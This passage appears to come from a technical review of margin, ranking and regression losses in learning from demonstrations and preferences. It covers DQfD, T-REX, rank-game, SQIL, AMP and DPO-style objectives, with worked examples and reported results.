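### One rival or all of them

In the example, the action valued at 4.6 also falls short of the margin, by 0.4, but the DQfD loss doesn't include it because only the highest rival counts. This matters more when there are thousands of actions. In *Policy learning in SE(3) action spaces*, Wang, Kohler and Platt (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to build structures from blocks. Each action combines a position in a 90 × 90 image with one of eight rotations, which gives 64,800 possible actions. Their *strict* version of the loss averages the shortfalls of all the actions that miss the margin. In the example, that average is (1.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.75, and a training step lowers the values of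 both rivals.

Both versions of the loss push on the rival actions with the same total strength, but the strict version spreads that push over every action that violates the margin. Because a network shares its weights between actions, a signal about many of them at once may be more useful than a signal about one. There would be little to gain if each value were a separate entry in a table.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, also acts on every action other than the demonstrated one. It extends the logistic loss to more than two options and, like the logistic loss, never stops widening the gaps between the demonstrated action's value and the others. An earlier method, ADET, combined it with Q-learning. Wang and colleagues warn that cross-entropy drives the values of the other actions towards minus infinity, causing serious errors in Q.

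They tested all three losses with two network designs. One chose position and rotation together, and the other chose the position and then the rotation, which left fewer competing actions at each choice. The reward was 1 for a finished structure and 0 otherwise, and both margin losses used m = 0.1. The table gives the average reward late in training on three tasks: a house of regular blocks, and two houses of irregular blocks whose heights took either two values or a continuous range.

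| Loss | Position and rotation chosen | Regular blocks | Two heights | Continuous heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict margin | together | 0.930 | 0.928 | 0.781 |
| Strict margin | in turn | 0.930 | 0.939 | 0.763 |
| DQfD margin | together | 0.658 | 0.803 | 0.515 |
| DQfD margin | in turn | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.608 |
| Cross-entropy | together | 0.914 | 0.904 | 0.720 |
| Cross-entropy | in turn | 0.727 | 0.906 | 0.666 |

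The DQfD loss improved on every task when each choice had fewer competing actions, while the strict loss hardly changed. This would be expected if the DQfD loss is weak because it corrects one competing action at a time. Cross-entropy did much worse on the regular blocks when the robot chose step by step, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its badly wrong action values led to poor choices.

They report that the strict loss beat the better version of ADET by 4% on average and the better version of DQfD by 16%, although the scores they list imply a lead of about 12% over DQfD. In a harder setting, where the arm also controlled height and tilt, the strict loss again came first on all five tasks, and its lead grew with task difficulty.

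Hoang, Dinh and Nguyen (2023), in *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations*, kept the strict loss for similar tasks with 1,048,576 possible actions. They also gave the agent a series of intermediate goals taken from the expert's observations. This improved performance with 4 to 20 times fewer expert actions, so the margin loss applied to fewer demonstrated actions.

### What the Atari experiments isolate

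Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, with four training runs per game. A person had played each game three to twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. They mainly compared DQfD with a strong deep Q-network trained without demonstrations.

DQfD outscored the other network over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and that network needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat the best human demonstration in 14 games and set a new record for deep reinforcement learning in 11. A network trained only to imitate the demonstrations, with a cross-entropy loss and no rewards, scored below the demonstrator in every game.

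Most of these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the margin loss, because DQfD also adds demonstrations and pre-training. Hester and colleagues tested the margin loss separately in two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, where the complete agent scored 4,740 and 21,793 points. Without the margin loss, the agent's scores started much lower and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss instead hurt early performance almost as much. They report these results as learning curves, without final scores for the reduced agents.

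In the same two games, Hester and colleagues also tested an agent that used cross-entropy instead of the margin loss, which is essentially ADET. This agent did worse than DQfD, especially in Montezuma's Revenge, but far better than two agents that stored the demonstrations without any loss to favour the demonstrated actions. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having some such loss, and the margin form adds a further gain. It is hard to say from only two games how general that further gain is. They also did not report results for margins other than 0.8, so it is unclear how much the size of the margin matters.

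### The action gap and errors in value

Besides keeping the values of untried actions low, the margin widens the action gap in demonstrated states, so errors in the values are less likely to change which action is chosen. With a gap of 0.8, the choice is guaranteed to stay the same if each value is off by less than 0.4, but with a gap of 0.05, each error has to be below 0.025.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) pursues the same benefit without demonstrations, by changing the Bellman update itself. The paper introduces a family of updates that lower the values of inferior actions but leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. One member of the family is *advantage learning*, an older algorithm by Leemon Baird. It subtracts α × (V(s) − Q(s, a)) from the usual target, where V(s) is the value of the best action in the state and α lies between 0 and 1. The best action loses nothing, and the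 others lose in proportion to how far they trail. Once the values settle, the new gap equals the true gap plus α times the new gap, so

new gap = true gap / (1 − α).

With α = 0.5, a true gap of 0.05 becomes 0.1 and a true gap of zero stays zero. A fixed margin would require a gap of 0.8 in both cases. Advantage learning preserves the true order of the actions but has to learn it from rewards, whereas the fixed margin takes the order from the demonstrator. Experiments on 60 Atari games support the claim that wider gaps help, but those gaps were proportional to the true ones, so the experiments do not directly test a fixed margin.

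### When the margin contradicts the true values

In fast-moving tasks, the true gap between actions is often tiny because the agent can correct a poor choice a moment later. An action in these Atari experiments lasts four frames, or about a fifteenth of a second. If the demonstrated action is worth 5.0 and doing nothing for one step leaves the situation unchanged, then waiting one step is worth 0.99 × 5.0 = 4.95, where 0.99 is the discount factor. The true gap is therefore 0.05, far smaller than the 0.8 that the margin loss requires.

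The game's rewards set the scale of these values. Hester and colleagues convert a reward of r points to log(1 + r), so a margin of 0.8 is slightly larger than a converted one-point reward.

During pre-training, nothing contradicts the margin. Once the agent has tried waiting, its own experience pulls that value towards 4.95 while the margin loss pulls it down. Write x for the learned value of the demonstrated action and y for that of waiting. If the Bellman targets stay fixed and all the losses have equal weight, training minimises

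(x − 5)² + (y − 4.95)² + max(0, 0.8 − (x − y)).

The minimum is at x = 5.375 and y = 4.575. The agent still picks the right action by a comfortable lead, but both values are now wrong by 0.375. Because the maximum selects the overestimate, it also enters the Bellman targets of earlier states. The loss can therefore inflate values itself, though by less than the inflation it is meant to stop from spreading.

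The block-building tasks have a related problem. Neighbouring positions in the image are 3 mm apart, and several of them may be equally good places to grasp a block. When they are, their true action values are equal, but the margin loss penalises every one except the demonstrated one.

Mistakes by the demonstrator are more serious. If the demonstrated action is worth 5.0 and another is worth 5.3, the same calculation gives estimates of 5.5 and 4.8. The agent keeps preferring the worse action even though its own experience has shown that the other is better. In this simplified setting, with a weight of w on the margin loss, a mistaken demonstration keeps the higher estimate whenever its true value is less than w below that of the better action. The margin only limits how far its estimate can exceed the other. This supports Kim and colleagues' decision to reduce the weight for their unreliable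 expert and leave the margin unchanged.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) object to adding a supervised loss to a reinforcement learning loss. They argue that the two losses are hard to optimise together because they have different aims, and that the combination can be very sensitive to noisy demonstrations. Their Normalized Actor-Critic uses a single reinforcement learning objective on both the demonstrations and the agent's own experience. It normalises the action values, which lowers the values of actions absent from the demonstrations without forcing the agent to copy every demonstrated action. It outperformed existing methods in several driving games and was robust to flawed demonstrations.

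### Learned rewards and flawed demonstrators

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined the margin loss with preference learning in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agent never receives the game's score. Instead, a reward model learns from comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds, using the logistic loss without a margin. The policy trains on this learned reward with DQfD, which includes a margin loss with m = 1 on human demonstrations. In most experiments, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons, up to 6,800 per run.

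A learned reward has no natural scale, so Ibarz and colleagues regularly rescaled it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. They describe this setting as important for stable training. It also fixes the margin at 20 standard deviations of the one-step reward. They still needed to control the reward scale even with a fixed margin between action values.

Whether demonstrations helped depended on the game. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare, agents that learned from preferences alone made no progress, but agents that also had demonstrations began to improve. In the racing game Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance. The human averaged 641 points. An agent trained on 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations scored about 1,600, while one trained with demonstrations and extra comparisons generated from them scored about 1,200. More comparisons improved the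 Enduro score only when the agent had no demonstrations.

A weak demonstrator didn't always hold the agent back. In Pong, the human lost by 8 points on average and never won a game, yet agents trained with and without demonstrations both learned to win by about 19 points.

Ibarz and colleagues phased out the margin loss during training to see whether it was responsible for the harm in Enduro. Scores in Enduro rose, which fits the calculation above. Once the loss no longer pushes the agent to copy the demonstrator, the agent can learn from its own experience to correct the demonstrator's mistakes. But scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell, so in those games the agent still needed the loss long after pre-training. No single schedule suited all the games, and Ibarz and colleagues list phasing out the loss among their unsuccessful ideas.

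They also discovered by accident that this reliance on demonstrations can be fragile. They had blanked out the score on the screen so that the agent could not see it. When the blanked area in the demonstrations was slightly misaligned with the one in the agent's own frames, performance dropped to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. They tried to make the agent more robust by adding noise and stronger regularisation, but this reduced performance significantly.

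## Ranked trajectories and regression to a fixed gap

The margin loss in DQfD also trains the agent to copy the demonstrator's mistakes. Learning from rankings of whole trajectories avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that any trajectory is perfect. The methods in this section score whole trajectories or policies, and they differ in whether they require a gap of a fixed size between the scores.

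### A margin of 1 for every comparison

In 2002, Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, trained a search engine on comparisons extracted from users' clicks. If a user skips the second result and clicks on the third, the third is probably more relevant. Each page has a score w · Φ, where Φ lists features of the match between the page and the query. The *ranking support vector machine* minimises

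½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ,

subject to w · Φ(preferred) ≥ w · Φ(other) + 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0 for every comparison. Here ξ is the slack, as in maximum margin planning, and C is its price. At the minimum, each slack equals a hinge loss with m = 1.

Joachims wanted the weights that put the fewest pairs in the wrong order, but no efficient algorithm is known for that problem. The total slack is a workable substitute. A pair in the wrong order misses the margin by more than 1, so the total slack is at least as large as the number of misordered pairs. Without the margin, w = 0 would satisfy every constraint with no slack.

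The objective has a single minimum, but training can stop before reaching it. Chapelle and Keerthi (2009) blamed the method's poor results in earlier evaluations on software that had not finished training. They developed much faster algorithms, and after complete training the method ranked documents very well.

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) used the same optimisation to train robots. The robot demonstrates a policy, and an expert ranks it against the earlier ones. The algorithm fits a score to all the comparisons so far, and the robot then searches for a new policy that combines a high score with novelty. To describe a policy, the algorithm groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and records the share of time the robot spends in each. This histogram, μ, is an estimate of the visitation distribution, and the policy's score is w ·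 μ.

Akrour and colleagues solve the optimisation by hand for a simple task, in which an agent starts at the left end of a row of states and should get as far right as possible. Here μ marks the states that the agent reaches. Suppose three policies get as far as states 2, 3 and 10. The solution gives state 3 a weight of 1, states 4 to 10 a weight of 1/7 each and all other states a weight of 0. The policies therefore score 0, 1 and 2, so going from state 3 to state 10 raises the score by the same amount as going from state 2 to state 3.

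The score range also depends on how many policies the expert has seen. If the robot demonstrates a fourth policy that stops at state 6, the best policy's score rises from 2 to 3, although its behaviour has not changed. A policy that gets beyond state 10 would score no higher than the best one so far, because unvisited states have no weight. The search therefore needs its novelty bonus, and the algorithm adjusts the weight of that bonus during the search.

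With real histograms, the penalty on w can matter more than the margin. For a single comparison between histograms a distance d apart, the best gap is the smaller of 1 and C × d². If two policies differ only in which cluster they spend 10% of their time in, then d² = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and with C = 1, the value Akrour and colleagues used, the gap is 0.02. Similar policies therefore get similar scores, even though the nominal margin is the same for every pair.

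The experiments in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* used a simulated robot with eight infrared sensors, and a program took the place of the expert. The robot had to demonstrate 39 policies, on average over 41 runs, to reach the end of a maze. It needed 140 when the expert's true preferences guided the search directly, without a learned score. In a task where two robots explored an arena together, the learned score reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold. Learning the score from the weights of the robot's neural network instead of from its behaviour did not have this benefit. The experiments show that a ranking loss can save an expert's time, but none of them used a different margin.

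In a follow-up, *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) reduced the role of the maximum-margin solution, pointing out that its weights never reward the discovery of new states. Their algorithm uses all the weight vectors that agree with the expert's rankings to choose the next policy to demonstrate. It learned a competent policy for the mountain car and a simulated cancer treatment from a couple of dozen rankings.

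### Rankings without a margin

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward function from ranked trajectories with the plain logistic loss. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and a trajectory's score is the sum of these rewards. T-REX then trains a policy on the learned reward.

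T-REX rules out a reward of zero without a margin. Zero reward is consistent with any single demonstration, but not with one trajectory ranking above another. Zero reward has a logistic loss of log 2 per pair, and any reward that orders the pairs correctly has a lower loss.

T-REX gets more training data from a few demonstrations by comparing short excerpts and labelling each pair by the ranking of the full trajectories. Some of these labels are wrong, because a poor attempt can contain a good stretch. This noise may help limit the gaps, because if similar excerpts appear on both sides of the ranking, their labels conflict like the votes of judges who disagree.

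Brown and colleagues still had to control the scale of the reward after training. For simulated robots, they trained five reward networks, divided each network's output by its standard deviation and averaged the results. For Atari games, they passed the reward through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The logistic loss fixes only differences between scores, so the sigmoid can compress the same difference by very different amounts. If the network gives two states scores of −1 and 2, the sigmoid turns them into 0.27 and 0.88. Adding 6 to every score fits comparisons of equal-length excerpts equally well, but the two rewards become 0.993 and 0.9997, which leaves the policy almost no difference to learn from.

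In seven of eight Atari games, T-REX outscored the best of its 12 demonstrations, all of which came from partly trained agents. In Breakout it scored 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Q\*bert it scored 32,346 against 800, mainly by repeating a trick that no demonstration contained. In Hero it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues report the best of three random seeds for each game, so these results don't show how much the runs varied.

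T-REX also worked with imperfect rankings. On a hopping robot, its performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Paid workers who ranked videos of the Atari demonstrations ordered 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a related method that produces its own rankings. D-REX clones the demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions and ranks the results on the assumption that more noise means worse behaviour. It then applies T-REX to these rankings. D-REX significantly outperformed the demonstrator on simulated robots and Atari games without any human ranking.

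Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learner will beat the demonstrator. Suppose that the true reward differs from a learned linear reward by at most ε in every state, and that the learned weights have a total absolute size of at most 1. The learner wins if

best possible return − demonstrator's return > ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ),

where ε_Φ is the largest difference between the learner's and the optimal policy's expected feature totals. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator must fall short of the best possible return by more than that. The size of the gap between demonstrations does not appear in the condition.

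A second result shows how much information the order alone contains. Each comparison rules out the reward weights on one side of a plane. If these planes were random, each would halve the remaining set of weights on average, so seven comparisons would rule out more than 99% of the original set. Real comparisons are not random, and D-REX uses noise to vary them.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises two objections. In complex tasks, more noise may not always make a policy worse, so D-REX's rankings can be wrong. Both methods also learn the reward once and keep it fixed while the policy trains, but the policy may reach states unlike any in the demonstrations, where the reward is unreliable. A larger margin between the demonstrations would not make the reward more reliable in those states. Adversarial imitation learning addresses this by refitting the reward as the policy changes.

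### The supremum loss

Adversarial imitation learning uses only one ranking, which places the expert above the current learner. The reward model looks for the reward f that separates them most,

sup_f ( E_ρE[f] − E_ρπ[f] ),

and the policy then tries to close that gap. Here ρ_E and ρ_π are the visitation distributions of the expert and the learner, and E denotes an average over them. Sikchi and colleagues call this the *supremum loss* and treat it as a ranking loss that maximises the gap instead of asking for a particular size.

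Scaling up the reward widens any positive gap, so the supremum is infinite unless something limits f. One can restrict its range or subtract a penalty ψ(f), as in the general objective in *RIZE*. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) and its successors include such regularisers.

Even when the range of rewards is restricted, the policy has to chase a reward that changes most abruptly when the learner has almost succeeded. For example, suppose a task has two squares, A and B, and the expert spends 75% of the time in A while the learner spends 25% there. With rewards between 0 and 10, the supremum loss assigns 10 to A and 0 to B. It assigns the same rewards when the learner reaches 70%. If the learner then overshoots to 80%, the rewards swap, so A gets 0 and B gets 10.

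### Regressing the reward to k and zero

Sikchi and colleagues replace the supremum loss with a regression. Their method, rank-game, trains the reward towards k wherever the expert goes and towards 0 wherever the learner goes:

L_k = E_ρE[(R − k)²] + E_ρπ[R²].

Each side has its own target, so the loss also fixes the level of the rewards.

The targets conflict wherever both the expert and the learner go. For a single state-action pair, the loss is ρ_E(R − k)² + ρ_π R². Setting its derivative to zero gives 2ρ_E(R − k) + 2ρ_π R = 0, and therefore

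R* = kρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π).

The best reward is k times the expert's share of the visits. In the example with k = 10, A gets 10 × 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25) = 7.5 and B gets 2.5. The expert's average reward is 0.75 × 7.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 6.25 and the learner's is 3.75. The realised gap is therefore 2.5, although the target in the loss is 10. The table shows what happens as the learner approaches and then passes the expert's 75%.

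| Learner's time in A | Supremum loss: rewards for A and B | Regression: rewards for A and B | Realised gap with regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 and 0 | 7.50 and 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 70% | 10 and 0 | 5.17 and 4.55 | 0.03 |
| 75% | any | 5.00 and 5.00 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 and 10 | 4.84 and 5.56 | 0.04 |

With the regression, the rewards change gradually and become equal when the learner matches the expert. This also avoids the trouble that hard margins had near the expert in inverse reinforcement learning, where the required weights grew without limit. The price is that the "fixed gap" is a target the reward can reach only when the expert and the learner have no states in common. In general, the realised gap is k × D, where

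D = ½ Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π)² / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

measures how different the two distributions are. D is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they don't overlap.

The regression is closer to the supremum loss than it looks. Write R = R′ + k/2, which moves the two targets to k/2 and −k/2. Expanding the squares gives

L_k = k²/2 − k × [ E_ρE[R′] − E_ρπ[R′] − (1/k)(E_ρE[R′²] + E_ρπ[R′²]) ].

Minimising L_k is therefore the same as maximising the gap minus a squared penalty on the rewards, and raising k only weakens that penalty. The penalty limits the rewards, as it did in support vector machines and maximum margin planning. An adversarial method with this regulariser would learn the same reward, apart from a constant.

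Once the learner matches the expert, R* is flat at k/2 everywhere the expert goes, so a new policy would learn nothing from it. Sikchi and colleagues observed that their method trains good policies but does not produce robust, reusable rewards.

### What the performance theorem guarantees

Sikchi and colleagues prove that a learner is close to the expert once the reward and the policy have each settled against the other. Let ε_π be the most return that the policy could still gain under the learned reward. Let R_max be the upper limit on that reward, and let 2R_max²ε_r be the largest difference between the loss on the available samples and the loss on unlimited data. Then

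D ≤ [ (1 − γ)ε_π + 4R_max√(2ε_r) ] / k.

If the expert's unknown reward lies between 0 and R_E, the difference in true return between expert and learner is at most

4R_E / (1 − γ) × √( [ (1 − γ)ε_π + 4R_max√(2ε_r) ] / k ).

The proof bounds the distance between the fitted reward and R*, adds the policy's own shortfall, and converts the resulting bound on D into a bound on the return.

When k equals R_max, a larger k improves the guarantee only if the reinforcement learning algorithm finds a relatively better policy with larger rewards. Sikchi and colleagues read the formula as favouring values of k up to R_max, the largest k allowed, and they set the two equal in their experiments on the size of k. The reward-error term is then 4R_max√(2ε_r)/k = 4√(2ε_r), whatever the value of k. The policy term, (1 − γ)ε_π/k, doesn't automatically shrink either, because ε_π is in units of the learned reward.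 If every reward doubles, the same policy falls short by twice as much, and the term stays the same.

The guarantee is also too loose to explain the experiments. The true difference in return cannot exceed R_E/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if the fraction under the square root is below 1/16. With k = R_max and a perfect policy, ε_r must be below 1/8192. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, guaranteeing this would require more than 100 million independent samples of the expert's behaviour even for one fixed reward function, but the main experiments used a single expert trajectory.

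The theorem describes how good the learner is at equilibrium but does not show that training reaches equilibrium. It does not directly cover any of the four properties called stability.

### Why an intermediate k can work best

The two squares also show what k does during training. Suppose the learner chooses A or B once per episode and maximises reward plus entropy with a temperature of 1. Its best response to the current rewards is to choose A with probability σ(R_A − R_B). At equilibrium, this probability must match the ρ_π that produced the rewards. For three values of k, the table gives the equilibrium and how far the policy can move towards its best response between reward refits without causing growing oscillations around the equilibrium.

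| k | Learner's time in A at equilibrium (expert: 75%) | Largest policy update that still settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | the whole way |
| 10 | 69% | 57% of the way |
| 100 | 74% | 7% of the way |

When k is small, the entropy bonus outweighs the reward and keeps the learner too random. When k is large, the learner ends up close to the expert, but only if it moves in small steps. An algorithm that adjusts its temperature would make this effect less clear.

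Sikchi and colleagues found that the choice of k strongly affected learning. Of the values they tested, intermediate ones worked best, and k = 10 was the best. They attribute this to the effects of reward scale on optimisation and on the action gap. There may be another reason, because the calculation with two squares also predicts that an intermediate k works best, even with exact rewards and values.

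### The experiments on the loss

The main experiments used six simulated bodies, from a three-link swimmer to a humanoid. Each method learned from one expert trajectory, which recorded states but not actions, and trained for two million steps. Sikchi and colleagues repeated every experiment five times and rescaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100.

They tested two schedules. Under *policy as leader* (PAL), they train the reward almost to convergence on the latest policy's behaviour, then train the policy for a few steps. Under *reward as leader* (RAL), they train the reward on the behaviour of all past policies, so it changes more slowly. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm resembles RAL because it keeps a growing list of policies.

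To test the loss, Sikchi and colleagues also ran both schedules with the supremum loss, keeping the other settings the same, including a limit of ±10 on the rewards. They call these versions IMIT and their own versions RANK. The table shows the mean score and standard deviation over the five runs.

| Task | IMIT-PAL | RANK-PAL | IMIT-RAL | RANK-RAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 105.9 ± 3.1 | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 100.4 ± 3.6 | 99.3 ± 1.5 |
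| Hopper | 86.5 ± 7.7 | 87.1 ± 16.1 | 92.3 ± 8.6 | 99.3 ± 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 90.7 ± 15.2 | 94.1 ± 3.6 | 96.8 ± 2.5 | 101.1 ± 7.5 |
| Walker | 75.6 ± 1.9 | 93.9 ± 0.7 | 94.4 ± 2.9 | 93.2 ± 1.3 |
| Ant | 82.4 ± 9.1 | 98.9 ± 1.8 | 78.1 ± 4.2 | 93.2 ± 3.0 |
| Humanoid | 94.5 ± 3.2 | 96.8 ± 3.3 | 91.3 ± 9.3 | 94.5 ± 4.1 |

RANK had the higher mean in nine of the twelve comparisons. Its largest gains were on Ant under both schedules and on Walker under PAL. On Walker under RAL, the supremum loss did slightly better.

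RANK also had the smaller standard deviation in nine comparisons, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it. If scores follow a normal distribution, two such estimates must differ by a factor of about three before chance is an unlikely explanation. Four pairs in the table differ by that much, and all four favour RANK: Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant under PAL, and Hopper under RAL. The clearest results against RANK, on Hopper under PAL and HalfCheetah under RAL, differ by less. The table therefore provides modest evidence that RANK makes runs more consistent.

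On Humanoid, replacing IMIT-PAL's supremum loss added only 2.3 points to its score of 94.5, which had a standard deviation of 3.2. Among older adversarial methods that also use a supremum loss, one based on GAIL scored 3.9, and a variant that reuses past experience scored 19.3 with a standard deviation of 32.2. Most of the improvement over these methods on this task, in both score and consistency, must therefore come from the training schedule and other implementation details.

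Of the two schedules, PAL adapted faster when the hopper's expert switched from hopping forwards to hopping backwards during training, because RAL first had to unlearn its old comparisons. RAL recovered faster when the hopper became 20% heavier instead.

### Interpolated rankings

The RANK versions in the table also train on artificial intermediate behaviour, so their results do not isolate the effect of the fixed target. The algorithm averages a learner trajectory and an expert trajectory step by step in several proportions and gives each mixture its own target between 0 and k. This trains the reward model to assign rewards that rise smoothly from the learner's states to the expert's.

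Sikchi and colleagues obtained faster learning than with evenly spaced targets by using a curve that rises more steeply near the learner. For k = 10, an equal mixture of the two trajectories has a target of about 6.2 instead of 5, so the gap between neighbouring behaviours is no longer constant.

Without the mixtures, RANK-PAL learned more slowly and its learning curves varied much more between runs. Both versions regress the expert's rewards to k and the learner's to 0, so the steadiness cannot be due to the fixed gap alone. The mixtures also led to more efficient and stable learning than three other ways of smoothing the reward: weight decay, a limit on how sharply each layer of the network can respond, and averages of randomly paired states. Sikchi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over earlier methods to the loss, the range of the reward and the timing of updates. They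 describe the mixtures' contribution as relatively small, though the direct comparison suggests it is larger for consistency between runs.

Extra rankings can also reduce the gap between the expert and the learner. Suppose three behaviours have no states in common and the data contain all three comparisons between them. The best behaviour has a target of k in both of its comparisons, and the worst has a target of 0 in both. The middle one has a target of k in one comparison and 0 in the other, so its reward settles at k/2. If the behaviours overlap, the gap between the best and the worst can shrink as well, which loosens the theorem's guarantee.

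With many overlapping behaviours, the regression may not even preserve their order, because it pulls each state's reward towards a target, while the ranking concerns the average over a whole behaviour. When Sikchi and colleagues tested this on randomly generated behaviours, the fitted rewards preserved nearly all the rankings when there were many states, but fewer as the number of behaviours grew. With only an expert and a learner, the regression cannot reverse the order, because the realised gap, k × D, is never negative.

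### Preferences for a pen and a door

The expert's states alone were not enough for two harder tasks, turning a pen to a given orientation with a simulated hand and opening a door with a robot gripper. The agent almost never succeeds at either by chance, so it gets little guidance early on. All the earlier methods that learn from states failed, even with more expert data, and so did rank-game with interpolated rankings.

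Sikchi and colleagues then added ten trajectories from another agent's training history, ranked by the true reward, and placed the expert above all of them. With these rankings, rank-game solved both tasks. T-REX, which learns from the rankings alone, solved neither, whether it had 10, 20 or 50 trajectories. The comparison shows that it helps to combine rankings with an expert and refit the reward during training, but the two methods differ in too many ways for it to be strong evidence about the regression loss.

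On the door task, performance remained close to the expert's when Sikchi and colleagues flipped up to 60% of the preferences at random. At that level, more of the preferences are wrong than right, so the rankings can hardly be guiding the agent. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that the preferences only shape the reward and leave the expert's behaviour optimal. The extra trajectories might also help by adding states to the reward model's training data. Training on the same trajectories, ranked completely at random, would help to separate these explanations.

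### Other methods with fixed targets

Fixed targets can also work without a reward model. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every learner step a reward of 0, and trains action values on equal amounts of both. If a state-action pair appears in both sets, its average reward is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_π now covers all the learner's past behaviour. This is R* with k = 1, and Sikchi and colleagues describe SQIL as a special case of their loss with constant rewards.

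The reward for imitating the expert therefore fades here too, as the improving learner adds more and more expert-like steps to its memory with a reward of 0. The equal split keeps the average reward for such steps at 1/2 or more, which is the k/2 of the regression. Reddy and colleagues found that the fading did no harm if they stopped training once the error in the values had levelled off.

SQIL solves nearly the same problem as behavioural cloning with a penalty on the size of the implied reward, which is the idea behind RCAL. On seven tasks, including Atari games and a car-racing game, SQIL outperformed behavioural cloning and performed comparably to GAIL. In the racing task, the learner's car started at a right angle to the track, which the demonstrations did not cover. SQIL's constant rewards encouraged the learner to return to familiar states.

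*LS-IQ* connects SQIL with adversarial imitation through a squared penalty on the rewards of both the expert and the learner, the same kind of penalty that appears when L_k is expanded. It also gives the learner's steps a fixed reward target and the expert's steps a fixed target for the action value Q. Because the Q target doesn't depend on the network's own estimates, it cannot rise with them, which would prevent one form of drift. But *LS-IQ* leaves open how much bias this target introduces and why it is so important for stabilising learning.

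In character animation, *AMP* (Adversarial Motion Priors, 2021) also uses fixed targets. It trains simulated characters to perform tasks in the style of recorded motion clips. Its discriminator, d, is trained by regression to output +1 on the clips and −1 on the character's own movements, and the style reward is max(0, 1 − 0.25(d − 1)²). The best discriminator is d = (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π), which is R* rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. When the character's movements match the clips, d is 0 and the reward is 0.75 everywhere. The motion was comparable in quality to that of the best methods that track a chosen clip frame by frame, and AMP needed no hand-designed rule for choosing the clip.

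*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026), a recent successor, instead describes the discriminator as a binary classifier with labels of 1 for the clips and 0 for the character. The best classifier still outputs the ratio ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), but the score inside its sigmoid is log(ρ_E/ρ_π). For movements that occur only in the clips, this score grows without limit, whereas the least-squares version has a finite target. The paper notes that implementations may add penalties on the discriminator's gradients or on the score inside the sigmoid to stabilise training.

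## Fixed margins in objectives that train language models directly

Rank-game first fits a reward to fixed targets and then trains a policy on it. The methods most often used to train language models on comparisons skip the separate reward and apply the loss to the model's own probabilities. Widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses therefore immediately changes what the model writes, so an unlimited gap is a more direct danger than in a reward model.

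### How DPO turns a policy into a reward

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward r to comparisons and then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The *KL divergence* is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The reference is usually the same model before preference training. As Tang and colleagues recount, the best policy is

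π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Because Z is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. DPO puts the remaining difference into the Bradley–Terry model and trains π on it directly.

The DPO loss is log(1 + exp(−βh)), where h is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and the gap is Δ = βh. If β = 0.1 and training has made the preferred response three times as likely as under the reference and the rejected one half as likely, then h = log 6 ≈ 1.8 and Δ ≈ 0.18. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to Δ has then fallen only from 0.5 to 0.46. When β is small, the model has to move far from the reference before this gradient shrinks much.

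### Three losses on the same gap

Tang and colleagues write the losses of DPO, SLiC and IPO as f(βh), where f is the logistic loss for DPO, the hinge loss for SLiC and the squared target loss for IPO. The hinge and squared target losses have a margin of 1.

While the policy is still close to the reference, h is small and

f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βh + ½f″(0)β²h².

The linear term widens the gap and the quadratic term pulls it back towards zero. The ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| measures the strength of the quadratic term relative to the linear one. It is 1 for the squared loss (IPO), ½ for the logistic loss (DPO) and 0 for the hinge (SLiC). Early in training, DPO with β = 0.1 therefore behaves like IPO with β = 0.05, and SLiC has no quadratic term. Further from the reference, the approximation fails, and the gap keeps growing under DPO but not under IPO or SLiC.

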